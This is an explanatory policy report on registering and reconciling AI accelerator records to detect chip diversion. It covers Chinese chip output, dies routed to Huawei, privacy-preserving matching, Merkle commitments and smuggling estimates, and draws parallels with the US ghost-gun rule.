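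Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled on 17 August 2026 that ATF's ghost gun rule is unconstitutional. He found that it burdens a Second Amendment right to make and repair one's own guns. He also found it too vague, because ATF weighs eight factors, such as time, expertise and equipment, without specifying when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong", according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026).

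The decision leaves the rule in force for most sellers. Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that the injunction protects one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and the members of one gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. It covers only four of the manufacturer's products. But it also protects people who join the group later, so the number protected can grow.

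The Trump administration has disappointed gun-rights groups by keeping the rule's definition of a frame or receiver. In late August it was still deciding whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust in* (2026). State laws are in doubt too. A federal judge found Delaware's ban on unfinished frames unconstitutional in September, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’* reports that the state has asked her to reconsider.

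### Did the rule reduce recoveries?

Recoveries stopped rising quickly after the rule on kits took effect, but the available evidence isn't enough to tell how much of that the rule caused. The Trace (2025) reports that the national count grew by less than 1 percent in 2023, its smallest increase in seven years. ATF's figures suggest that the count fell by about 11 percent if conversion devices, which the rule did not target, are excluded. The size of this drop is uncertain because a separate ATF table that sorts recoveries by type lists fewer conversion devices.

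State and city counts also fell. California police recovered 10,877 ghost guns in 2021, 10,098 in 2022 and 8,340 in 2023, according to state figures reprinted in Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?*. In Baltimore, the number fell from more than 500 in 2022 to 309 in 2024, ABC News reports.

All of these are before-and-after comparisons, with no comparison group of places that the rule didn't affect. California had begun passing its own strict laws, and its decline started in a year when the federal rule was in force for only four months. Everytown reports that recoveries of guns made from kits by Polymer80, a leading brand, fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024, but it credits lawsuits and state and local measures as well as federal regulation. Crime gun recoveries were also falling overall. A stronger study would compare states that already had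 strict laws in August 2022 with states that had none, since the federal rule should have had more effect in the second group.

Two findings suggest limits to what the rule could do. The Trace checked 12 online retailers known for selling kits and found at least four still offering them, which a former ATF expert thought was probably illegal. Everytown found 3D-printed guns turning up more often while Polymer80 guns declined, so some makers may have switched to 3D printing, which doesn't depend on a seller whom ATF can license.

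### Accelerators that China makes for itself

If a country designs and makes its own accelerators, those chips don't appear in export or import records. Export controls can work without a list of these chips, because the main purpose of the controls is to control American technology. An international limit on computing power would need one, since a state could declare every accelerator it imported and keep its own production secret.

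Chinese-made AI chips are the main case, and outside estimates of how many China makes vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress one estimate in June 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher one that September in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans the same month and those of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, in December.

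| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Accelerators | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Huawei's capacity in 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | US government assessment, with no method published |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei's output in 2025 | About 800,000 | Model of the supply of dies and memory |
| Bloomberg | Huawei's planned output of its 910C model in 2026 | About 600,000 | People familiar with the plans |
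| Bloomberg | Cambricon's planned output in 2026 | About 500,000 | People familiar with the plans |

The two estimates for Huawei in 2025 differ by a factor of four, perhaps partly because they count different chips. SemiAnalysis included accelerators built from dies Huawei had stockpiled, while Kessler may have meant only what China could newly manufacture. The figures for 2026 are plans, and manufacturers can easily fall short of them when many dies are faulty. Bloomberg reported that only about one in five of Cambricon's most advanced dies worked.

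Huawei has the serial numbers of its accelerators, but no foreign government does. If China joined a registry, Huawei could supply them within days, but other states would have no exporter's list to check them against.

### Dies ordered under another name

Some of Huawei's stockpile came from Taiwan. US rules had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die's design. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

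Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei now had them all. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. The 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would make a million accelerators, minus those that fail during packaging.

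These dies resemble the gun kits. In both cases, a factory made the difficult part and sold it before it legally or practically counted as the finished product, and someone else completed it out of sight. A registry that starts with the packaged accelerator would have missed all of the dies, because they were packaged in China. TSMC's production records did include them, but under the wrong customer's name.

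The 2022 gun rule's remedy of starting the record at the unfinished part should work better for chips. O'Connor objected that nobody can say when a block of plastic becomes a frame. Dies avoid this problem because the foundry finishes each wafer at a definite moment, with a definite number of dies on it. The foundry could report that number, and whoever packages the dies would have to account for each one as an accelerator, a reject or unused stock. A front company could still place the order, but it would soon have to explain where its accelerators were.

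### Chips sold before the registry

A large number of accelerators would already be in use when any registry began, and many of them have probably changed hands since their first sale. Chinese companies also legally bought A100s before the October 2022 export controls, and weaker chips after that.

The maker presumably still knows these chips' serial numbers and first buyers, but the current holders are unrecorded. A government could ask owners to declare their old accelerators by a deadline, but owners with something to hide would not comply. It could also copy the rule for gun dealers and require anyone who repairs or resells an old accelerator to register it first. That would gradually add the chips of honest owners to the registry. An accelerator that stays in one secret data center and never needs an outside repair would remain unregistered.

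Old chips matter for less time than old guns do. Guns made before the Gun Control Act still turn up in ATF's trace requests more than 50 years after it passed. An accelerator made before a registry might be worth little after ten years, because newer ones do far more work for the same electricity. But five-year-old A100s now sell for high prices, so it would be unwise to count on a period much shorter than ten years.

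### What a perfect match leaves out

Suppose a state declares 100,000 imported accelerators. The exporters' lists, the importers' lists and the data centers' lists agree on every number, and every chip passes attestation. The state also has 60,000 accelerators of its own make in an undeclared building. Reconciliation finds no discrepancy, because it can only compare entries that somebody made:

accelerators present = listed accelerators + unlisted accelerators

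Matching chips to their records tests whether the records are correct, but not whether they include every chip. More accurate serial numbers or stronger cryptography would not change that. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and they ask separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

An inspector inside a data center can find unlisted chips by checking each accelerator's serial number against the registry. If the data center is undeclared, someone first has to find it. An accelerator uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 60,000 of them would need about 90 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone who can see the electricity grid's records. A state could split the accelerators among many small sites, but they would then be less useful for training one large model.

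The other approach is to estimate how many accelerators a country could have made and subtract the number it declares. The basic calculation is:

accelerators made = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per accelerator

A plant that processes 50,000 wafers a year, with 80 dies on each wafer and two dies in each accelerator, makes 600,000 accelerators if 30 percent of the dies work and a million if half of them do. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers but was unsure of the yield could be wrong by 400,000 accelerators, and so would be unable to tell whether 60,000 had been hidden. Packaging plants are a better place to count because most faulty dies have been discarded by that stage.

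The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the dies, can limit the number of accelerators more tightly than the supply of dies. A 910C needs eight stacks, and very few companies make them. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 accelerators. But Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, so an estimate has to include that stock. A designer can also avoid the limit by using slower memory, which reduces performance somewhat.

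### A garage and a fabrication plant

Chinese accelerators would be easier to monitor at the point of manufacture than ghost guns, because inspectors would have only a short list of plants to watch. One person with a printer can make a gun in a basement, and there may be thousands of such people. An advanced chip requires a fabrication plant that costs billions of dollars and uses lithography machines that only a few companies in the world can build.

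That makes unrecorded production much easier to notice for chips than for guns, but much harder to act on. The police who searched the Wisconsin basement needed only a warrant from a state court, whereas no foreign inspector can get a warrant for a plant in Shanghai. Governments usually want to find the unmarked guns on their territory, but a government may itself have ordered the chip production it is supposed to disclose. A count of its accelerators would then depend on whether it had agreed to let inspectors into its fabrication and packaging plants.

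## How would exporter, importer and data-center records be matched chip by chip?

To match the records, someone would collect lists of chip identifiers from the exporter, the importer and the data center, and look for identifiers that are missing from a list or appear in two places at once. A laptop can compare such lists in seconds, but finding out why an identifier is missing takes much longer. The reason will often be a late delivery, a repair or a typing error.

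### What one record contains

A chip registry needs six facts about each event in a chip's life: the chip's identifier, its parent server, its holder, what happened, the date and the site. These invented records follow accelerator 1001 from export to repair:

| Chip | Parent server | Holder | Event | Date | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | S-4410 | Exporter | Shipped | 3 February | Taoyuan, Taiwan |
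| 1001 | S-4410 | Importer | Received | 9 February | Port Klang, Malaysia |
| 1001 | S-4410 | Data center operator | Installed | 2 March | Johor, Malaysia |
| 1001 | None | Data center operator | Sent for repair | 14 August | Johor, Malaysia |
| 1001 | None | Repair depot D-3 | Received | 20 August | Singapore |

Both the seller and the buyer should record each handover. If only the seller reported it, the seller could claim to have passed on a chip that the buyer never received. Nobody should be able to overwrite a record. A correction should be a new record, so that an investigator can see what the company originally wrote.

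The closest existing model comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for every warhead, with a new entry each time someone moves, repairs or dismantles it. The entries have much the same fields as the table above, plus some that a chip registry could usefully copy. A yes-or-no field marks exceptional events, and a text field gives the reason. Each entry also includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks its link to the next one.

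### What the leftovers mean

List E contains the identifiers of the chips that the exporter shipped, and list I those that the importer received. List S, from the data center, should contain only chips that it has proved it holds, preferably by attestation, in which each chip signs a challenge with its secret key. All three lists need the same cut-off date. E should also combine the lists of every exporter that supplies the site, since chips bought legally from other exporters would otherwise appear in S but not in E.

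Writing E − I for the identifiers on E but not on I, the comparison can leave four kinds of remainder:

| Remainder | Innocent causes to check first | What diversion would look like | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| E − I | Shipment in transit, delivery in several parts, typing error | Theft on the way, or a shipment that went somewhere else | Get the carrier's delivery record, then ask the importer to check the boxes |
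| I − S | Chip in storage, under repair or switched off | The importer or data center sold the chip after delivery | Find the chip's last record and ask its last holder to produce it |
| S − E | Replacement from a repair depot, transfer from another site, typing error | A substitute fills the place of a chip that someone sold | Look up which company should have the chip and ask it |
| Same identifier at two sites | A move that only one site has recorded, typing error | Someone copied the identifier, or showed inspectors the same chip twice | Challenge both chips at the same moment |

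A typing error usually leaves two unmatched serial numbers. If the exporter lists 48213 and the importer types 48218, the first number appears only on the exporter's list and the second only on the importer's. Software can pair unmatched numbers that differ by one character and prompt the importer to check the chip again. But it shouldn't correct the record automatically, because some pairs will be real substitutions of one chip for another, especially when a maker numbers its chips in sequence.

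A chip registry needs a time limit for deliveries. In one of Perry's examples, treaty rules give Russia 72 to 80 hours to move a warhead by train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, and a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia marks the entry as exceptional and explains the delay, and the United States either accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission. A chip registry could similarly set a normal delivery time for each route and send a query only when a shipment exceeds it. A smuggler could lie about the weather, but officials can check it, and an exporter whose shipments are always late will soon stand out.

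Someone must also be responsible for a chip while the query is open. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the most recent holder of missing wafers and dies should be responsible for them. For finished chips, this would make the exporter responsible for everything in E − I until the importer confirms receipt, and the importer responsible from then until the data center does the same. Each holder would then have a reason to demand a prompt receipt from the next one.

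A phone call should resolve most queries. For the others, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand the temporary shutdown of a group of chips, and finally impose partial penalties. The list was written for states, but an agency could also use it with a company.

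### Ten thousand accelerators

Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, eight to a server. The importer reads every identifier and confirms all 10,000, so its list (I) matches the exporter's (E). Three months later the data center reports the same number of accelerators and servers. Its staff copied the identifiers from the delivery papers, so its list matches too.

The registry's verifier now challenges every accelerator at the site:

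| Result | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Proves an identifier on the exporter's list | 9,904 |
| Proves an identifier from another consignment | 48 |
| Does not answer | 48 |
| Total reported by the data center | 10,000 |

Only 9,904 of the 10,000 exported identifiers have been proved to be at the site, so 96 are unaccounted for. The totals, the server numbers and the list the staff copied do not show this gap.

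At least 48 of those 96 accelerators must be elsewhere, because accelerators from another consignment are in their places. The other 48 might be the ones that didn't answer. They could be faulty or switched off, or somebody could have replaced them with dummies. If *k* of the silent accelerators turn out to belong to the original consignment, then:

accelerators elsewhere = 96 − k, where k is between 0 and 48

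So between 48 and 96 accelerators are missing from their places. This assumes that the data center has no others, so an inspector should check the spares room before accusing anyone.

The location of the 48 unmatched chips may help explain them. If they are spread one each across 48 servers, they are probably replacements for accelerators that failed. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, a site this size would need about 75 replacements in three months, so 48 would not be unusual. If they fill six whole servers, technicians may have replaced six complete baseboards, or someone may have swapped out the chips in six servers to sell the originals.

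In either case, the next step is to ask the supplier which accelerators came back for repair. Suppose its depot has received accelerators with 48 of the missing identifiers, and the 48 silent accelerators are originals in six servers that were waiting for a power supply. All 96 are now accounted for, and the only mistake was not recording the repairs.

In a worse outcome, the depot never received the missing accelerators, and the ones that did not respond turn out to be dummies. The 48 unexpected accelerators belong to a company in another country, which still lists them at its own data center. Investigators then have 96 identifiers to look for and a second site to inspect, where 48 accelerators are presumably missing too.

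Inspectors need to identify broken accelerators too, even though nobody can train a model on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to work, so an operator could show that its chips are idle by stacking them on a table. This would show that 48 accelerators were not in use, but not which 48 they were. An operator could sell the originals and display 48 old or broken boards from any source. The inspector would still have to read the identifiers on the boards or get the chips working long enough to answer a challenge.

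### Why hashing the serial numbers isn't enough

In the scheme described so far, the registry sees all three lists. Companies may not want to reveal their customers or capacity to it, and states have similar concerns about sharing information with each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers records of who owns chips less sensitive than records of how they use them, but notes that a hostile state could use a list of data centers to choose military targets. It adds that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

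The exporter and the data center could each hash their identifiers and compare the results without showing the originals. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string.

Someone who can't reverse a hash can still guess the input, hash the guess and compare the results. Edward Felten made this point in 2012 on the blog of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a laptop can hash all of them in a few minutes. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), written for Australia's statistics bureau, gives the general rule that a hash is safe only if the input was chosen at random from a set too large to search, which for modern security means at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

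Serial numbers are much shorter than that. If they have 13 digits, there are ten trillion possibilities. According to figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), one RTX 2080 Super, a gaming graphics card, can calculate about 5.7 billion hashes a second. It could try every 13-digit number in about half an hour. If the guesser knows the first four digits, perhaps from the label on one chip, the search would take less than a second.

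Makers also tend to assign numbers in patterns, which makes them easier to guess. MAC addresses, which identify phones and laptops on a network, begin with a code for the manufacturer. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) cites a finding that only 0.1 percent of the possible codes are in use, so an attacker can skip nearly all the others. Telephone numbers have the same weakness. Austria has about 9 million people and more than 500 billion possible phone numbers, but *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how researchers used numbers they already knew to infer which blocks were in use. Chip serial numbers would be just as easy to guess if the maker assigned them in sequence.

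The companies could add a long secret value to every serial number before hashing it. If the secret were 128 bits long, an outsider with a million of those graphics cards would need about 1.9 quadrillion years to try every possibility. But the exporter and the data center would have to use the same secret, or the same serial number would give them different hashes. Since both would know the secret, each could still guess the serial numbers on the other's list.

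### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common while hiding the rest. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a common version. Applied to chips, it would work like this:

1. The exporter hashes each of its identifiers and encrypts the result with a secret key. The data center does the same with a different key.
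2. They exchange the encrypted lists.
3. Each encrypts the other's list again, with its own key.
4. They compare the results. The encryption is of a kind where the order of the two keys makes no difference, so an identifier on both lists ends up as the same value.

In symbols, if *H(x)* is the hash of identifier *x*, and *a* and *b* are the two secret keys, the encryption raises the hash to the power of the key:

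(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

Neither party can test guesses against the other's encrypted list by itself, because it doesn't have the other's key.

The parties can arrange for only one of them to learn the result. If that is the exporter in the 10,000-chip example, it learns which 9,904 of its identifiers are at the site, and therefore which 96 are not. It also learns how many other chips the data center entered, but not their identifiers, so it can't tell who else supplies the site. A more private version reveals only the number of matches. The companies could start with that version and stop if all 10,000 matched.

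But the method doesn't stop anyone from entering a false list. A dishonest data center could enter the identifiers of chips it has already sold, so it should enter only identifiers verified with the chips themselves. A dishonest exporter could add thousands of guessed identifiers to find out which of a competitor's chips the data center owns. Similarly, someone can upload made-up phone numbers to a messaging app to learn which ones have accounts. A chip registry could require the maker's digital signature with each identifier, which an exporter couldn't guess.

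*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* also warns that private set intersection is hard to deploy for lists as large as a messaging app's. WhatsApp has around three billion accounts, while one shipment has thousands of chips, so list size should be less of an obstacle for chip tracking. The number of comparisons may be a bigger obstacle. To find the same identifier at two sites, every site's list has to be compared with every other's. With 100 sites, that takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 private comparisons, whereas a registry with access to all the lists would need only one search.

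### Fixing the list before the inspection

A data center could also change its list after learning what inspectors plan to check. A commitment prevents this by fixing the list without revealing it. The data center hashes its list together with a long random number and publishes the hash. Later it reveals the list and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nothing has changed. The random number prevents others from guessing the list from the hash, and the data center doesn't have to share it in advance because nobody is matching this hash against another.

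*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) shows how to reveal such a list in parts. It addresses a deadlock in which the United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites before inspections began, and North Korea feared that the declaration would serve as a list of targets. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would commit to the full declaration at the start, then reveal one site at a time, shortly before each inspection.

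The method builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry separately, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry was in the original list, its owner reveals that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. For a list of 10,000 chips, that takes 14 hashes, and the other 9,999 entries stay hidden. An inspector could choose 30 servers, see only the 240 entries for the accelerators inside them, and check each one against the hardware.

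Philippe and colleagues also gave each of the 151,200 points on a map grid of North Korea its own place in the tree, including points with nothing there. If the United States suspected a location, North Korea could prove whether it had declared that location. A chip registry could likewise give a place to every serial number a maker has issued. If police in another country found accelerator 1001, the data center could prove whether it had claimed to hold 1001 on the date of its last commitment, without revealing anything about its other chips.

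A commitment shows only that the data center has not changed its list since committing to it. Someone has to inspect the hardware to find out whether the list was accurate in the first place.

Perry applies commitments to events as well as lists. Whenever a warhead moves, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new passport entry and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the hidden entry follows the agreed rules, such as a maximum travel time. At agreed intervals, the other country may choose some entries and ask to see particular fields. In a registry, a company could use the same method to prove, without naming any sites, that it had moved a chip only between approved ones.

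Americans and Russians might each suspect a hidden weakness in a hash function that the other side chose, so the passport uses one chosen by each side. Anyone trying to cheat would have to break both. An agreement with China could add a Chinese standard in the same way.

In Perry's system, each country draws on its own inventory database, so there is no second list to compare it with. The argument for trusting these databases is that an army with false records might lose track of its own warheads. That is persuasive for nuclear weapons, but much less so for a reseller that wants to hide 96 accelerators it has sold. The cryptography makes it easier for companies to agree to a comparison, but the lists must still come from parties with different interests.

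### What existing proposals would record

Researchers have proposed chip registries for several years, usually as part of a plan to regulate AI training. These researchers mostly describe one authoritative list and ways to check its accuracy, and say little about how to compare several companies' lists.

Shavit's proposed directory would link each chip's unique identifier to its owner. An international consortium would monitor the chip factories and follow the wafers and dies until each finished chip reached its final owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would check a random sample. The small fraction of chips that individuals buy could be exempt. Shavit describes no separate lists for exporters and importers, but such lists would work well with the rule that the last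 holder is responsible.

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which the research group Convergence Analysis posted on a forum before the 2024 US election, considers a narrower American law. Makers would register new chips with BIS, and companies would report each transfer. Registration would need the cooperation of only two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. Requiring reports of transfers between foreign companies would be harder, because the United States would have to expand its rules on foreign goods made with American technology, and allies would probably object. The published summary explains what companies would report, but not how BIS would compare a seller's report with the buyer's.

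The most detailed rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, "where available", serial numbers. States would announce each planned transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval from a new technical body. For international transfers, the sender and receiver would agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction.

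These rules would produce nearly everything needed for E, I and S. The article that contains them also provides for "document and inventory verification" and lets the technical body demand chain-of-custody records. But it has no instructions for the body to compare the sender's, receiver's and site's identifiers or to deal with those that don't match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a chip registry as one option among many, and the declaration of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with the help of cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. This could detect large-scale diversion with much less paperwork than a full comparison. But a sample of 100 accelerators from the consignment of 10,000 would have a 38 percent chance of including none of the 96 missing ones.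 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses registries, including one in which data centers log the work their chips do. It warns that an operator could probably fake a log that contained little detail.

Other proposals would improve the "site" field of the record. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a central registry with location checks that measure how long a chip takes to reply to known servers. It estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips.

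| Proposal | Main record | How someone would check it | What three-way matching would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chip identifier and owner | Factory monitoring and random samples | Separate reports from exporter, importer and site |
| Convergence Analysis | New chips and transfers | Reports to BIS | A comparison of the seller's and buyer's reports |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, quantity and available serial numbers | Inspections, and approval of each transfer | A rule for comparing the lists and following up mismatches |
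| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Ownership of large groups of chips, possibly chip by chip | Random samples of the chain of custody | A check of every chip |
| IAPS | A central registry combined with location | Timed replies | Proof that shipped chips arrived |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the nuclear case that states should build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once there is the political will. For chips, this could mean first comparing exporters' and importers' lists, since those companies already handle the shipping documents, and then adding data centers' records as more of them become able to use attestation.

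The draft treaty also shows why the exporter's list should cover every chip. It exempts groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If the 48 accelerators known to have left their places in the example were H100s, a smuggler could store them in groups of 16 in three unconnected buildings. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade monitoring, but none of the buildings would have to appear in a state's register. The only sign of the missing accelerators would be 48 identifiers on the exporter's list that no data center could match to a chip.

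## Could the matching work for millions of chips a year?

The main work in matching several million AI chips a year would be investigating mismatches. How much work that takes depends on how often record-holders make mistakes and how many chips smugglers divert. If people copy serial numbers by hand, mistakes could easily outnumber diverted chips, but if machines read the identifiers, most mismatches should be worth investigating.

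### How many accelerators?

Chip makers don't consistently disclose how many accelerators they sell, so the research group Epoch AI estimates the numbers from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Its quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up as follows:

| Designer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.8 million | 3.6 million, to 26 October |
| Google | 2.2 million | 2.4 million, to 2 November |
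| Amazon | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| AMD | 0.5 million | 0.3 million, to September |
| Huawei | 0.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Total | About 8.5 million | About 9 million, incomplete |

Each unit in the data seems to be a packaged accelerator, since a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, which is consistent with counting the whole two-die package as one unit. A full count for 2025 would probably be 10 million or slightly more.

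These figures are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges span a factor of about two, and the Amazon figures are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million chips had shipped by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. The number in use was somewhat lower, because the total includes chips that owners have retired and some that may still be waiting for installation.

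According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The number of chips has grown much more slowly, because each new generation is more powerful. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but the later batch had almost three times the total computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, close to Epoch's estimate for the same quarter of 2025. A chip registry's workload should therefore grow more slowly than the industry's computing power.

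The examples below assume 5 million new chips a year, about half of world output. A registry for export controls wouldn't need to track every chip, since Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. But it would have to cover some American sales, because smugglers also buy there. One of the companies that pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper was in Houston.

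### Fifteen thousand mistakes

If an exporter, an importer and a data center each list the same 5 million chips, the lists contain 15 million entries. At 200 bytes per entry, that is 3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Recording ten more events per chip, such as repairs and resales, would add 10 gigabytes.

Now suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong and smugglers divert 0.5 percent of the chips:

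false mismatches = 5,000,000 × 3 × 0.001 = 15,000

diverted chips = 5,000,000 × 0.005 = 25,000

Investigators would face 40,000 mismatches a year, of which 25,000 would be real. This assumes that each bad entry is for a different chip and causes one mismatch, and that the data center lists only chips it has proved it holds.

Forty thousand queries a year would be about 6 percent of the trace requests ATF received in fiscal 2025. If staff resolved them in 9.3 days on average, as ATF does, about 1,000 would be open at any time. At two hours each, the 40,000 queries would take 80,000 hours a year, or about 45 full-time jobs. If an hour cost $100, the total would be $8 million, or $1.60 per chip. Epoch puts the price of a B200 at about $37,000.

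The two hours and the $100 are guesses. A typing error may take a few minutes to correct, but both figures are probably too low for chips that have really disappeared, because a stolen server in another country could take months to find.

The number of false mismatches depends heavily on the error rate:

| Entries with a mistake | False mismatches a year | Diverted chips, at 0.5% | Share of mismatches that are real |
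|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150,000 | 25,000 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 25,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1,500 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 0.001% | 150 | 25,000 | 99% |

These error rates are assumed for illustration. A rate of 1 percent is plausible for hand copying, because one mistyped character in about 1,300 would make 1 percent of 13-character serial numbers wrong. About 30 percent of guns reach ATF misidentified, but police have to recognize thousands of models. Warehouse workers who handle one product all day should do far better.

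A barcode scanner, or software that reads the identifier from the hardware, should move a registry toward the bottom of the table, as long as each record-holder takes its own reading.

Machines can't prevent every false mismatch. If 20 million accelerators are in use and owners replace 3 percent a year, technicians make 600,000 replacements a year. If they forget to report one in 20, there will be 30,000 mismatches, twice the number of bad entries in the example. Chips that don't respond to a challenge could cause even more work. If a verifier challenges all 20 million every month and 0.1 percent are switched off or under repair, it would get 20,000 failures a month, although many would be repeat failures by the same chips and a grace period would remove most of them.

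Investigators can save time by looking at whole consignments, because mistakes tend to be scattered and diverted chips usually leave in groups. If the 5 million chips travel in 5,000 consignments of 1,000, a 0.1 percent error rate produces an average of three false mismatches per consignment. If the mistakes are independent, only five or six consignments a year will have ten or more by chance, so investigators could start with the consignments that have at least ten.

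A smuggler who knew the threshold could take five chips from each consignment, but to divert 25,000 that way, he would have to steal from all 5,000 consignments. Mistakes that aren't independent are a bigger problem. If someone uploads the wrong file, all 1,000 chips in a consignment will fail to match, though an error that large is easy to recognize.

### Phones identify themselves

Mobile phone networks already check serial numbers automatically. Every phone has a unique number called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when it registers. According to IAPS, the network compares the number with a central blocklist and rejects the phone if someone has reported it stolen. Nobody reads or types the number, so clerical errors during the check should be rare.

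The check works largely because a phone is of little use without a network. An accelerator can train a model in a building with no connection to its maker, so a smuggler can avoid the check. The blocklist also depends on honest owners, who want to report stolen phones, whereas a company that has secretly sold its accelerators has a strong reason not to report them missing.

Phone networks only check for the numbers of phones known to be stolen, so their system is closer to tracing than to reconciliation. A similar check would still be useful for chips after a comparison had produced a list of missing ones. A maker could consult that list whenever somebody asked for a repair, a warranty replacement or technical support. This would find missing chips only when a smuggler, or an honest company that had bought from one, asked for help.

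### Is less than half of one percent diverted?

The 0.5 percent in the example comes from Nvidia's statement to Tom's Hardware about recent court cases. That share of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000. Nvidia also said that governments, researchers and media had all found diversion to be insignificant.

Independent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. It also lists public allegations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. The table compares these figures with the 7.4 million accelerators that Nvidia sold from January 2024 to late October 2025:

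| What counts as diverted | Chips | Share of Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Public allegations, without Super Micro and Megaspeed | About 27,000 | 0.4% |
| All public allegations | About 157,000 | 2.1% |
| Epoch's estimate, low end | 211,000 | 2.8% |
| Epoch's estimate, median | 466,000 | 6.3% |
| Epoch's estimate, high end | 1,086,000 | 14.7% |

The percentages are slightly too high, because the smuggling estimates run to the end of 2025 but the sales figures stop in October. Sales for the full two years were probably about 8 million, which would lower each share by roughly a tenth. In addition, some of the smuggled chips were A100s that Nvidia had sold earlier.

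The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases mostly determine whether the public cases support Nvidia's claim. Epoch attributes about 80,000 chips to the Super Micro case, based on the full $2.5 billion of purchases. Prosecutors give an amount for only about a fifth of that, but they allege that "most of the servers" went to China. For Megaspeed, Epoch counts the gap of about 50,000 chips between the company's imports and Nvidia's records. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

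Nvidia's figure may fairly describe what courts have established, but it is almost certainly too low an estimate of all smuggling.

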